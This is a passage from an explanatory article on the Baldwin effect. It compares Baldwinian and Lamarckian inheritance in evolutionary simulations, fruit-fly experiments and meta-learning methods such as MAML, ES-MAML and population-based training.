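The reason is that the model gives a higher score to an individual with a higher limit, even when both succeed on the same guess. If three individuals with limits of 250, 1,000 and 2,000 all succeed on guess 100, they score 12.4, 18.1 and 19.05 respectively. A higher limit also gives an individual more chances to succeed. Selection acts on differences between individuals within one generation, so it favours the high limit, even though a population with a lower one would be more likely to end up with the solution inborn. In this model a higher limit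 carries no penalty. If longer learning had its own penalty, the conflict could be weaker.

### When plastic alleles are rare

Fontanari and Santos also found that learning lowers the chance of an innate solution when plastic alleles are rare at the start and the rest are split almost evenly between 1 and 0. Evolution without learning already succeeds fairly often under those conditions, especially with shorter genomes. For 15 genes and 1,000 individuals, the formula Santos and colleagues fitted to their runs gives a success rate of about 90 per cent.

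Learning probably does harm here by letting an almost perfect genome spread before a perfect one does. Suppose that 5 per cent of the alleles in a population with 20-gene genomes are plastic. Genomes without a 0 are then about seven times as common as perfect ones, and have about two plastic alleles on average. An individual with such a genome scores over 19.9, so its genes, including the plastic alleles, spread almost as fast as those of a perfect individual. Drift can then make the plastic alleles permanent. Without learning, the same individual would score 1, and a perfect genome could still spread through the population.

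### Which parts become innate?

In the 1987 model, all 20 connections are equally important and equally hard to learn, so only chance decides which ones stay plastic. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths made the parts of a trait differ in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (2020). Each of their 1,000 simulated organisms had several genes, and each gene either guaranteed one part of the trait or left the organism to learn it with some probability. No allele produced a wrong setting. Learning did not directly reduce fitness, but it could fail. At the start, nine in ten alleles were plastic, and mutation kept producing more plastic alleles.

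Selection made inborn alleles most common for the parts of the learned solution that were hard to learn, that mattered most to fitness, or that other parts depended on. Inborn alleles did not take over completely, because mutation kept restoring plastic alleles until it balanced selection. When organisms could also learn from others, which made common skills easier to acquire, the shift towards inborn alleles weakened and sometimes reversed. Morgan and colleagues reproduced some of these effects in evolutionary simulations with human participants as the learners.

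## When does learning speed up selection, and when does it slow it down?

Learning speeds up selection when it widens the relative differences in fitness between good and bad starting points, and slows it down when it narrows them. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning did both. It first helped selection move the population towards the solution, then left selection too weak to remove the last plastic alleles. Later researchers found both effects in networks that learn from examples, and worked out a rule for telling which one will occur. A 2026 proof shows that narrowing the differences can also help, because it lets a population leave a local peak.

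### Too little training and too much

In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork evolved a population of 200 small networks that had to recognise the letters A to E on a grid of 9 × 9 pixels. Four fixed detectors at each of 49 positions responded to lines in different orientations, and trainable connections led from these 196 detectors to five output units, one for each letter.

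The genome set the starting weights. For each position and letter, two bits determined which of the four detectors began with three times the weight of the others, for a total of 49 × 5 × 2 = 490 bits. Training then adjusted the weights with the perceptron rule, which corrects them after mistakes. Selection was Baldwinian, and a network's fitness was the number of letters it classified correctly after training.

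Keesing and Stork used two imaginary networks to explain what they expected. At birth, network A recognises one letter and network B recognises two, so without training B is more likely to reproduce. But A's weights lie closer to a combination that works for all five letters. After moderate training, A recognises four letters and B still recognises only two, so selection favours A. After long enough training, both networks recognise all five and are equally likely to reproduce, although A's genome is better.

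The simulations showed the same pattern. With 20 training presentations per network in each generation, performance at birth rose faster than without training. Training typically raised a network's score by only about 5 per cent over its score at birth, so the high scores of later generations came mostly from the selection of their ancestors rather than their own training. With about 500 presentations, every network classified every letter correctly, and the starting weights improved more slowly than at any other setting.

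Keesing and Stork also found that unequal training worked better than equal training. They gave each network a random number of presentations between 0 and 40, so the average was still 20. Suppose network A recognises three letters at birth, while network B needs 15 presentations to reach the same level. If both get 20, they score the same. If every number from 0 to 40 is equally likely, B gets too few about 37 per cent of the time and then scores less than A. With random training, selection therefore continues to favour good starting weights after equal training would have stopped it. By Keesing and Stork's measure, evolution with equal training did twice as well as evolution alone, and evolution with random training did four times as well. They ran each setting only five times, on one easy task, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact factors.

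### What a cost of learning does

Dependence on training has no disadvantage when everyone gets plenty of it. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, made this into a general condition for genetic assimilation. Suppose that an individual is born with behaviour I and learns behaviour J. Let f(I) and f(J) be the fitness of individuals that have these behaviours from birth, and let C be the cost of learning to get from one to the other. The learner gains f(J) − f(I) and pays C, so its fitness is

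f(I) + [f(J) − f(I)] − C = f(J) − C

Among individuals that can all learn J, the fitness of the inborn behaviour doesn't affect an individual's overall fitness, so selection acts only on differences in C. If C is larger than the gain from learning J, an individual does better keeping its inferior inborn behaviour.

Learning always has some drawback in nature, but in a simulation it has one only if the scoring includes it. Mayley distinguished posthumous assessment, which scores an individual once it has finished learning, from continual assessment, which adds up its performance over its whole life. Continual assessment automatically penalizes a slow start, whereas under posthumous assessment the experimenter has to subtract a penalty. Mayley classed Hinton and Nowlan's model as continual assessment in effect, because it penalizes each guess.

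The other condition, which Mayley called neighbourhood correlation, is that behaviours an individual can easily learn must also be reachable by a few mutations. Because mutation changes genomes rather than changing behaviours directly, a behaviour that is one small step away for a learner may be many mutations away for its descendants, and the genomes in between may be much less fit.

Mayley tested both conditions with a population of 100 genomes of 20 bits. At the start they were all near-copies of one random genome, to imitate a population that had converged before its environment changed. Fitness was the number of 1s in an individual's behaviour, which was also a string of 20 bits. A learner could change one bit of its behaviour if that raised its score. In some runs, making this change carried a penalty of 0.5 points. Each offspring had a 10 per cent chance of a mutation in a single bit.

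In the simpler version, the behaviour was a copy of the genome. Evolution found the string of twenty 1s without learning, but it took fewer generations with learning, and the fewest when learning carried no penalty. Learning without a penalty left only about 15 per cent of the final population with all 20 bits right at birth, roughly what Mayley expected from mutation alone. With the penalty, about 90 per cent had them all right, and the rest were new mutants.

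In the other version, the behaviour was a copy of the genome if the genome had an even number of 1s, and its opposite if the number was odd. An individual whose genome has a single 1 therefore starts with nineteen 1s in its behaviour and can learn the twentieth. But a genome that produces all twenty from birth differs from this one in 19 bits. The first mutation towards it gives a genome with two 1s, whose behaviour also has only two, so the score after learning falls from 20 to 3. Evolution failed on this version with or without learning, and the penalty made no difference. Mayley pointed out that the test was deliberately extreme, since most genetic algorithms allow larger jumps between genomes.

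In the experiment, only the last bit supports Mayley's conclusion that assimilation does not occur when learning carries no fitness penalty. A random genome has about ten correct bits, but even without a penalty the population ended with 19 or 20, because a learner could correct only one bit and needed to be born with the rest. Keesing and Stork's networks also became better at birth without a penalty for training, because twenty presentations were too few to make up for poor starting weights. A limit on learning therefore has the same effect as a penalty until the population is so close to the solution that learning can always complete it.

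### A rule for guiding and hiding

Mayley introduced the names guiding and hiding for the two opposite effects in a later paper, in 1997. Learning guides evolution when it increases the selection for better genomes, and hides genetic differences when it lets worse genomes catch up. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, gave a mathematical rule for which of the two happens. Let x be an individual's inherited value on some scale where higher is better, f(x) its fitness without learning and f_L(x) its fitness with learning. Their gain function is the ratio

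g(x) = f_L(x) / f(x)

Learning speeds up evolution if g rises with x, slows it down if g falls, and has no effect on its speed if g is constant. Speed here means how far the population's average x moves in one generation, when each individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness.

The smallest possible case has two individuals, with x = 1 and x = 2, whose fitness without learning equals x. The average x is 1.5. The fitter individual is expected to have 2/3 of the offspring, which raises the expected average to 1.67 in the next generation. The table shows what happens when learning changes their fitness in different ways.

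| Effect of learning on fitness | Fitness of the two | Gain g of the two | Offspring of the better one | Next average x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 and 2 | – | 67% | 1.67 |
| Adds 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1.5 | 60% | 1.60 |
| Adds √x | 2 and 3.41 | 2 and 1.71 | 63% | 1.63 |
| Doubles fitness | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 67% | 1.67 |
| Adds x² | 2 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 75% | 1.75 |

In the √x row, learning slows evolution even though the better individual gains more points than the worse one (1.41 against 1). Their relative numbers of offspring depend on the ratio between their fitness values, which falls from 2 to 1.71. Learning increases this ratio only if the better individual's fitness grows by a larger proportion than the worse one's, which is what a rising gain function means. Paenke and colleagues first prove the rule for two individuals, then show that it still holds each time another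 individual is added to the population.

The rule explains both halves of the 1987 result. Without learning, every incomplete genome has a fitness of 1, so its gain equals its expected fitness after learning, which rises as 1s replace plastic alleles. When a 1 replaces the last plastic allele, the gain falls from nearly 20 to 1, because a perfect genome has a fitness of 20 with or without learning. Learning therefore removes almost all the advantage of being born with the solution.

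In Papaj's model of insects adapting to a new host plant, which Paenke and colleagues analysed, learning hides inborn differences from selection throughout. Each insect is born with a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. Each learning trial closes about 6 per cent of the remaining gap, and fitness depends on the average response over 100 trials. Without learning, an insect born at 0.75 has a fitness of 0.94 and one born at 0.25 has 0.44, less than half as much. With learning, the values are 0.998 and 0.984. Learning has a cost here because an insect that starts badly has a lower average response, so selection still favours the better-born insect, consistent with Mayley's argument. But the advantage is only 1.4 per cent, which shows that a cost of learning can make selection favour an inborn solution without making that selection strong.

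The effect of learning on the speed of evolution also depends on when in life individuals improve. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, compared scoring individuals at the end of life with scoring them throughout it. If all individuals improve along a curve of the same shape, scoring throughout life weakens the effect of learning but does not reverse it. If the shape depends on the genome, the result can change. In one simulation, learning eventually tripled everyone's fitness, which by itself would not change the speed of evolution. But evolution sped up when individuals with better genomes made most of their progress early in life, and slowed down when those with worse genomes made most of theirs early.

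In an experiment on real animals, learning sped up selection for one preference and slowed it down for another. Mery and Kawecki let fruit flies choose between pineapple and orange as a place to lay their eggs, and bred only from the eggs on one of the fruits. In some lines, they first put a bitter chemical on the other fruit so that the flies could learn which one to prefer. When they selected for pineapple, the inborn preference for it rose from 42 to 48 per cent in 23 generations without learning, and to 55 per cent with it. When they selected for orange, the preference rose from 58 to 72 per cent without learning, but only to 66 per cent with it.

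Kawecki and his co-authors later suggested that flies with a middling preference gain most from learning. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right one has little left to learn. The gain would then rise and later fall as preference shifted toward the right fruit, and the pineapple lines started lower on that curve than the orange lines. A simulation with such a gain function reproduced the direction of both results, though the changes were smaller. The simulation is weak evidence for the explanation, because Paenke and colleagues chose the shape of the gain function to fit the two results.

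The rule is also limited to predicting one generation at a time for a population on a single upward slope, so it cannot predict how long a population needs to cross a valley between two peaks. It does suggest that hiding could help a population cross, because if learning reduces the advantage of being exactly on a local peak, it also weakens the selection that keeps the population there.

### A proof that hiding can help

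Benito and colleagues proved how large this benefit can be on one family of problems. A candidate solution is a string of n bits, divided into blocks of length k, and the best string is all 1s. From left to right, each complete block of 1s adds k points to the score, up to the first incomplete block. That block adds k − 1 points, minus one for each 1 it contains, and later blocks add nothing. The problem is deceptive because each 1 added to the first incomplete block lowers the score until the last one completes the block.

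The search keeps a single parent. In each iteration it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Learning is hill climbing. The learner checks all n strings that differ from its own in one bit, moves to the best of them if that raises the score, and repeats this until no single flip helps. For blocks of four bits, the first incomplete block earns the following points.

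| Number of 1s in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at birth | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Points after learning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without learning, the search gets stuck when a block is 0000, because it rejects strings with one, two or three 1s in that block, which score less. To escape, it must flip all four bits in the same iteration, which has a probability of about 1/n^4. For blocks of length k, the wait is on the order of n^k iterations. The string has n/k blocks, and the search gets stuck in a fixed proportion of them, so the run takes on the order of n^(k+1) iterations.

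Under Lamarckian inheritance, a mutation to 1110 is enough, because learning adds the last 1. The search needs only k − 1 simultaneous flips, so the total falls to the order of n^k. Smaller steps still don't help, because removing a 1 from 1100 raises the score. An offspring born with 1100 therefore climbs back to 0000, and the search writes 0000 into its genome, so the next mutation starts from 0000 again.

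Under Baldwinian selection, learning also takes the offspring with 1100 back to 0000, but its genome remains 1100. It scores 3, the same as its parent, so the search keeps it. All eleven settings with two 1s or fewer now have the same fitness, forming a plateau where there used to be a valley. Mutation can move the genome across the plateau one bit at a time, from 0000 to 1000 to 1100, without lowering its fitness. When the genome reaches a setting with three 1s, learning completes the block and the score rises. Each bit flips about once in n iterations, so for a fixed block length the crossing takes on the order of n iterations. With n/k blocks to complete, the run takes on the order of n² iterations.

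The exponent no longer depends on block length. For a 100-bit string in blocks of four, ignoring constant factors, the search takes on the order of 10 billion iterations without learning, 100 million with Lamarckian inheritance and 10,000 with Baldwinian selection.

The constant factors depend on the block length k, however. The theorem keeps k fixed as the string grows, and the upper bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^k. The search across a plateau is blind, and only k + 1 of a block's 2^k settings lead off it. That is 5 settings out of 16 for blocks of four, but 21 out of about a million for blocks of 20. Baldwinian selection does well here because the deceptive parts are small and it can solve them one after another.

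### Success without assimilation

The population, here a single line of descent, succeeds without having to inherit the solution. A block that is complete after learning may have either k or k − 1 ones in the genome. Learning carries no fitness penalty, so selection favors neither. With blocks of four, one setting is complete in the genome and four are one bit short. All five are equally fit, and mutation moves between them at the same rate in both directions, so in the long run a block that is complete after learning is one bit short in the genome about four-fifths of the time.

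Performance at birth is poor as a result, because a string whose first block is 1110 scores 0 before learning, whatever the other blocks contain. An individual that reaches the maximum score through learning therefore has about a four in five chance of scoring 0 at birth. This is another example of Mayley's case in which learning carries no fitness penalty, and here many small gaps in the genome add up to a complete dependence on learning.

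Because of these gaps, learning also takes a lot of computation. Benito and colleagues first counted iterations, each of which can include a long climb. They then counted every string the search has to score, pessimistically assuming that each step of a climb requires scoring all n neighbours. A Lamarckian offspring starts close to a local peak and needs only a few steps, so each iteration takes on the order of n evaluations. A Baldwinian offspring has to repair its unfinished blocks again in every iteration. The number of these blocks grows in proportion to n, so each iteration takes on the order of n² evaluations and the whole search takes on the order of n^4.

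| Block length k | Evaluations without learning | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^3 | n^3 | n^4 |
| 3 | n^4 | n^4 | n^4 |
| 4 | n^5 | n^5 | n^4 |
| 5 | n^6 | n^6 | n^4 |

By this count, Baldwinian selection is the slowest of the three for blocks of two, as fast as the others for blocks of three, and the fastest for blocks of four or more. A more efficient program can reduce the computation the climbs need. But even if a Lamarckian iteration took no more computation than a single evaluation, the total would still be of the order of n^k, and Baldwinian selection, without any such reduction, would be faster for blocks of five or more.

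### The same comparison on graphs

The graph experiments by Benito and colleagues had no such tidy structure. They used three families of random graphs, each in a small size (200 to 300 points) and a large size (700 to 1,200). They tuned the settings on other graphs, then ran every scheme three times on 7,500 graphs for each of the six combinations of family and size. The table gives the average size of the largest set of points found with no edge between any two.

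| Graphs | Without learning | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, small | 26.5 | 30.4 | 33.0 |
| Erdős–Rényi, large | 30.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
| Barabási–Albert, small | 140.2 | 143.1 | 143.4 |
| Barabási–Albert, large | 405.7 | 429.0 | 433.6 |
| RB, small | 17.0 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| RB, large | 31.2 | 37.1 | 36.9 |

Baldwinian selection clearly beat Lamarckian inheritance on the Erdős–Rényi graphs, where each pair of points has the same chance of sharing an edge. The gap was small on the other graphs, and Lamarckian inheritance did slightly better on the large RB graphs. A specialised solver did better on some sets, averaging 45.6 on the large Erdős–Rényi graphs.

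The procedure that stood in for learning in this task only removed points that conflicted with others. Lamarckian inheritance made each removal permanent unless a later mutation or crossover restored the point, while a Baldwinian genome passed the conflicting points on to its descendants. This may account for part of the difference. On the edge-cutting task, the procedure climbed to a true local peak, and the averages on the large Erdős–Rényi graphs were 23,862 edges with Lamarckian inheritance, 23,857 with Baldwinian selection and 23,549 without learning.

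Baldwinian populations also stayed more varied than Lamarckian ones, as one would expect if many different genomes reach the same score. On the small Barabási–Albert graphs, each Baldwinian run found an average of about 14,300 different sets of the best size it reached, compared with about 440 for each Lamarckian run. But more varied genomes did not always produce more varied solutions. In the edge-cutting task on the same graphs, the Lamarckian populations found about twice as many different best solutions, even though they were less varied.

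Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, evolved chess-playing agents in ten runs with learning and ten without. How often the agents agreed with a fixed move predictor varied more across the runs with learning. The variance was 2.36 times as large, but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio is 0.78 to 6.35, and only one of two tests for a difference was significant (p = 0.041 and p = 0.367).

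The graph results also depend on how one counts computation. Every scheme was allowed 40,000 evaluations, but a whole round of repair or climbing counted as part of one evaluation. When Benito and colleagues timed the search for sets without shared edges on a sample of the large RB graphs, a run took 2.5 seconds without learning, 3.4 seconds with Lamarckian inheritance and 19.7 seconds with Baldwinian selection. On those graphs, Baldwinian selection did no better than Lamarckian inheritance despite the extra time.

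## Can selection on initial weights produce fast-learning deep networks?

Selection on initial weights can produce networks that learn new tasks quickly, but so far only small networks. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind evolved the initial weights and learning settings of networks that then learned by gradient descent. Evolution can solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning, so they looked for tasks that require learning.

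### From one target to a family of tasks

In Hinton and Nowlan's model the useful wiring never changes, so a genome can in principle contain the whole solution. Fernando and colleagues instead used families of related tasks. In one family, the network had to reproduce a sine wave after seeing ten points on it. The wave's height ranged from 0.1 to 5, and its sideways shift varied by up to half a cycle.

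A network with fixed weights produces the same curve whichever wave it is tested on. The best such curve is the average of all the waves, which is a wave about 1.6 high and gives a mean squared error of about 3. No genome can do better without learning, so complete genetic assimilation is impossible. Evolution can supply only what the tasks have in common, and each individual has to learn the rest. Optimising a learner so that it quickly learns new tasks from a family is called meta-learning.

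### How the outer loop scores a starting point

The genome contains the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate. The program handles each individual as follows:

1. It copies the inherited weights.
2. It takes N gradient steps on the data of one task.
3. It scores the resulting weights on that task and discards them.
4. It returns to the inherited weights for the next task, and adds up the scores.
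5. If the individual reproduces, its offspring receive the original weights and settings with random mutations.

In the notation used earlier, the fitness of a starting point s becomes a sum over tasks:

F(s) = f₁(L(s, e₁)) + f₂(L(s, e₂)) + …

### The same search with derivatives

A year earlier, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, had pursued the same aim without a population. Their method, MAML, keeps a single set of initial weights θ and improves it by gradient descent. Let Eᵢ(θ) be the error on task i and α the learning rate. One learning step on that task gives the weights

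θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Eᵢ(θ)

and MAML looks for the θ that minimises the total error after learning:

Σ Eᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σ Eᵢ(θ − α∇Eᵢ(θ))

If the score is the negative of the error and N is 1, Fernando and colleagues' F(s) is largest where this sum is smallest. The methods differ in how they improve θ. MAML differentiates through the learning step to calculate how changing θ would change the error after learning. Finn and colleagues call this "a gradient through a gradient". Evolution tries out mutated starting points and compares their scores.

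A single-weight example shows what both methods search for. Suppose the error is θ² on task A and 4(θ − 1)² on task B, so the right weight is 0 for A and 1 for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight 20 per cent of the way to its right value on A and 80 per cent of the way on B.

| Starting weight | Total error at birth | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
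| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.13 |

The best weight for a network that cannot learn is 0.8, close to the answer for B, where mistakes are more serious. The best starting weight for a learner is 0.2, because learning will correct most of the error on B. A mutation from 0.8 to 0.7 makes performance at birth slightly worse but improves the result after learning, so Baldwinian selection favours it. MAML reaches 0.2 by accounting for how much of a change in the starting weight survives learning, which is 80 per cent on A and 20 per cent on B. Calculating those shares requires second derivatives. A version of MAML that saves computation by leaving them out would settle at 0.5 in this example.

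*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) classifies both MAML and evolved starting points as learning whose results are not inherited, because both discard the learned weights.

MAML computes a direction of improvement for every weight at once, whereas evolution gets one score per individual. But evolution doesn't have to differentiate through the learning steps, so unlike MAML it doesn't become impractical for that reason when there are many of them, and it can also improve things that have no derivatives.

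### Fitting sine waves

Fernando and colleagues tested each generation on 25 new waves. For each wave, a network took five gradient steps on 10 training points, and the program then measured its error on 10 other points. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units, as in the MAML experiments. They tried two outer loops. One was a genetic algorithm with 100 individuals. The other was a natural evolution strategy, which keeps a mean and a spread for every weight, samples 25 individuals from them, and shifts both towards the samples that score best.

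Both reached errors similar to MAML's. Their networks also adapted faster than one trained on many sine waves in the ordinary way. By the end, the starting network produced a sine wave before it was given any points.

All individuals in a generation saw the same waves, so one generation used as much data as one MAML update, but it used far more computation. With 100 individuals each taking five gradient steps on each of 25 waves, the genetic algorithm took 12,500 steps per generation, while MAML would take 125 per update. So the result shows that evolution can find such starting points, but not that it is an efficient way to find them when derivatives are available.

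This test did not explicitly penalize learning, but limiting learning to five steps had the same effect as a penalty, as did the limit on training in Keesing and Stork's experiment.

### Running at the right speed or in the right direction

The other tasks used a simulated cheetah that moves in two dimensions. Its network learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Each individual went through ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds and had to discover from its rewards what each episode required. It updated its weights every 40 steps, or 75 times per 3,000-step episode.

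The genome also contained the 12 actions the network chose from, each a set of seven motor forces. Fernando and colleagues evolved a population of 500. Fitness was the total reward over the ten episodes, including the time before the network had learned what to do, so slow learning lowered fitness. Mayley calls this continual assessment.

In the speed task, the target speed rose by 0.2 from one episode to the next, within a range from 0 to 2. In the direction task, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes.

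| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising target speed | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Darwinian baseline |
| Alternating direction | Baldwinian | Darwinian baseline | Lamarckian |

The difference comes from whether the program reset the network's weights between episodes. In the Baldwinian runs, the network went back to its inherited weights before every episode. In the Lamarckian runs, it kept what it had learned, and its offspring inherited its weights from the end of the last episode.

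Keeping learned weights helps when each task resembles the one before. A cheetah that has just learned to run at speed 1.0 needs to run only 0.2 faster to reach the next target. If it instead started every episode from the same weights, the ten targets would be 0.5 away on average, even if those weights suited a speed in the middle of the range.

When the direction alternates, the learned weights are the wrong starting point for the next episode, because a cheetah that has just learned to run forwards must unlearn that before it can run backwards. The Lamarckian agents ended up running only backwards, whatever the episode required. The Baldwinian agents had nothing to unlearn, and selection could find initial weights from which they quickly learned either direction.

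Fernando and colleagues concluded that Baldwinian selection is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and Lamarckian inheritance when they are similar. But their Lamarckian runs differed from the Baldwinian ones in two ways, since the networks kept their learned weights between episodes and also passed them on to offspring. The carry-over between episodes is enough to explain the speed result, and that explanation would apply even to a single individual with no descendants. A run in which networks kept their learned weights between episodes but passed on only their initial weights would separate the two effects. Without that run, the experiment is better evidence about resetting a learner between tasks than about what its offspring should inherit.

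The order of the tasks also matters. If the same ten speeds came in random order, successive targets would differ by 0.73 on average, more than the 0.5 a reset cheetah has to cover. The Lamarckian advantage might then disappear, even though the range of tasks would be no broader.

### Faster learning instead of less

In the direction task, learning rates rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian selection but fell to 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance, which is 500 to 1,000 times lower. At that rate, the Lamarckian networks learned almost nothing. A likely reason is that whatever a network learned in one episode hurt its performance in the next.

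The discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one, also diverged. It fell to 0.92 under Baldwinian selection, so a reward 40 steps ahead counted for less than 4 per cent of its value. Under Lamarckian inheritance it rose to 0.9999, so the same reward counted almost in full. Both values were limits set by Fernando and colleagues, and selection might have moved the discount factor further without them.

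The Baldwinian networks came to learn faster but still needed to learn, whereas progress in Hinton and Nowlan's model means having less left to learn. Fernando and colleagues also tried to imitate the plastic allele more closely by adding one bit per weight to determine whether learning could change that weight. This improved neither learning speed nor final performance.

The direction result comes from only five evolutionary runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. The Baldwinian run with the extra bits came second to the one without them. If the schemes were equally good, the reported order would occur by chance about once in 30 times. The recorded behaviour is more convincing than the ranking, because the Baldwinian agents ran in either direction as required and the Lamarckian agents did not. But five runs are too few to establish how often Baldwinian selection succeeds,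 or whether Lamarckian populations always get stuck.

### Why population-based training is Lamarckian

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely known method that can look like Baldwinian selection because only the settings mutate. Many networks train side by side, each with its own settings. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one. The program then changes the copied settings slightly, and training continues from the copied weights.

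The copy therefore starts from what the other network has learned, which makes the method Lamarckian. Fernando and colleagues note that, unlike their own Lamarckian runs, population-based training does not mutate the learned weights. Jaderberg and colleagues also list earlier Lamarckian algorithms among the works similar to theirs.

A toy problem in their paper illustrates the difference. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), and a and b start at 0.9. One setting lets training reduce only a, and the other lets it reduce only b. A learner with either setting ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If a learner with the second setting copies the weights of one that has already reduced a to 0, it can reach the maximum score of 1.2. Under Baldwinian selection, each learner would start again with a and b at 0.9, so neither setting would score above 0.39.

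Population-based training tests new settings on networks that are already partly trained. It can find a useful schedule, such as a learning rate that changes during training, but it does not select for a good starting point. Jaderberg and colleagues used it successfully on video games, including StarCraft II, and on machine translation, but those successes are not evidence for Baldwinian selection.

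### Evolving MAML's starting point

Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, kept MAML's objective but replaced its outer derivatives with an evolution strategy. The method makes n noisy copies of the current initial weights, lets each copy learn a task, and scores it afterwards. It then moves the initial weights towards the noise that led to good scores:

θ ← θ + (β / σn) Σ vᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the noise added to copy i, σ the size of the noise, vᵢ the copy's score after learning, and β the size of the outer step. The method has no separate family lines, but it is Baldwinian in that it credits each score to the weights the copy had before learning.

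It also avoids second derivatives, which are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues note that the original MAML program calculated them incorrectly for such tasks, and that even correct estimates can be very noisy.

Song and colleagues compared their own method with MAML on four simulated bodies, allowing only a few trial episodes for learning. MAML generally did better at reaching a target speed. Their method did as well or better at running forwards or backwards, and it was more stable. On sine waves, their method approached the error of about 0.5 that Finn and colleagues had reported after one learning step on five points, but it needed surprisingly many iterations. Song and colleagues attribute this to gradients being more efficient wherever they are available.

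The evolution strategy is more useful when the inner learning has no usable derivative. In one task, an agent on a square had to find which corner brought a reward. When the wrong corners carried a heavy penalty, agents that learned by estimated gradient steps did badly, because a noisy step could send them into a penalty or teach them not to explore. Song and colleagues solved this problem by letting the agents learn by hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it raises the reward. The outer loop did not have to change, because it uses only the score after learning.

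### Networks that solve equations

The largest reported gains come from a design that evolves very little. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2023) applied Baldwinian selection to networks that solve the equations of physical processes such as heat flow. These networks ordinarily need a long training run for each new equation.

The genome has 37 numbers. Thirty-six are the means and spreads from which the program randomly draws the hidden layer's weights, and the last is a setting for learning. The hidden weights then stay fixed, and the program trains only the output weights. For linear equations, it finds the best output weights in a single least-squares calculation, which takes milliseconds. Fitness depends on how well the trained network solves a random batch of equations.

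In one test, the evolved networks had to predict the flight of a thrown ball for 100 new combinations of launch angle, speed and drag. Their mean squared error was 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Wong and colleagues also trained ordinary networks by gradient descent, then recalculated their output weights with the same least-squares method. The best of these had an error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 360 times as large. Because both kinds of network got their final output weights in the same way, the advantage must come from the hidden layers. Selection had favoured hidden layers that work well once the output weights are recalculated, whereas those of the ordinary networks had learned to predict trajectories directly.

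On another equation, Wong and colleagues report 70 times the accuracy of other meta-learning methods in 1/700th of the computing time. That comparison is less fair, because their networks had known solutions to learn from during evolution and the other methods differed in the data available to them. The study had no Lamarckian condition either, and one would be hard to devise because the genome has no place to store learned output weights.

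### Comparisons of inheritance since then

More recent comparisons of inheritance schemes are only indirectly relevant to the cheetah results. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes networks whose connections change during each trial, on control tasks such as balancing a pole and walking on two legs. The Baldwinian and Lamarckian versions learned at nearly the same rate and reached nearly the same final performance. If each population practised a single task, as is usual on these benchmarks, it did not face the kind of conflicting demands that trapped the Lamarckian cheetahs.

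On their graph problems, Benito and colleagues tested a mixture of Baldwinian selection and Lamarckian inheritance in which offspring inherit the improved solution with some probability. The best probability was usually low on problems where Baldwinian selection did well and high where Lamarckian inheritance did. The mixture did not consistently outperform the better of the two methods.

The study that sounds closest to the Baldwin effect, *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), does not test it. Ge and Cheng simulated a grid with room for 10,000 cells, each controlled by its own network, which competed for space and energy. In one condition, the first layer evolved while the later layers learned. But offspring inherited the learned weights of the middle layers, averaged over both parents when there were two, and only the output layer started afresh. Ge and Cheng call this "Lamarckian-like"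 and say that it does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

Ge and Cheng compared that condition with one in which all layers evolved and one in which all layers learned. They used a smaller and a larger network, with three training runs for each combination. In the smaller network, the conditions with learning scored about twice as high during training as the one with only evolution. They then froze the weights and let the trained networks compete. Networks that had only evolved won most often among the smaller ones, while networks in which all layers had learned won most often among the larger ones. Only 4 of the 15 pairings had the same winner in all three sets of runs. Because frozen networks cannot learn, the contests did not test whether evolution had made them better learners.

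Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, show how much the choice of control can matter. Their simulated creatures learn when to rest, feed or divide, and pass on part of what they have learned. With this inheritance, the population filled its world in all 20 runs. When Wu and colleagues replaced the inherited changes with random ones of the same overall size, the population filled its world in either none or 2 of 20 runs, depending on the method of randomisation. However, those random changes often affected situations that a creature could never meet. When the random changes affected the same situations as the learned ones, the population filled its world in 18 of 20 runs, although it took about three times as long. The creatures used small tables of values instead of neural networks, and no condition was Baldwinian. The study is still a reason for caution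 about the cheetah results, because the Lamarckian runs there had no control of this kind.

### How far this is from current models

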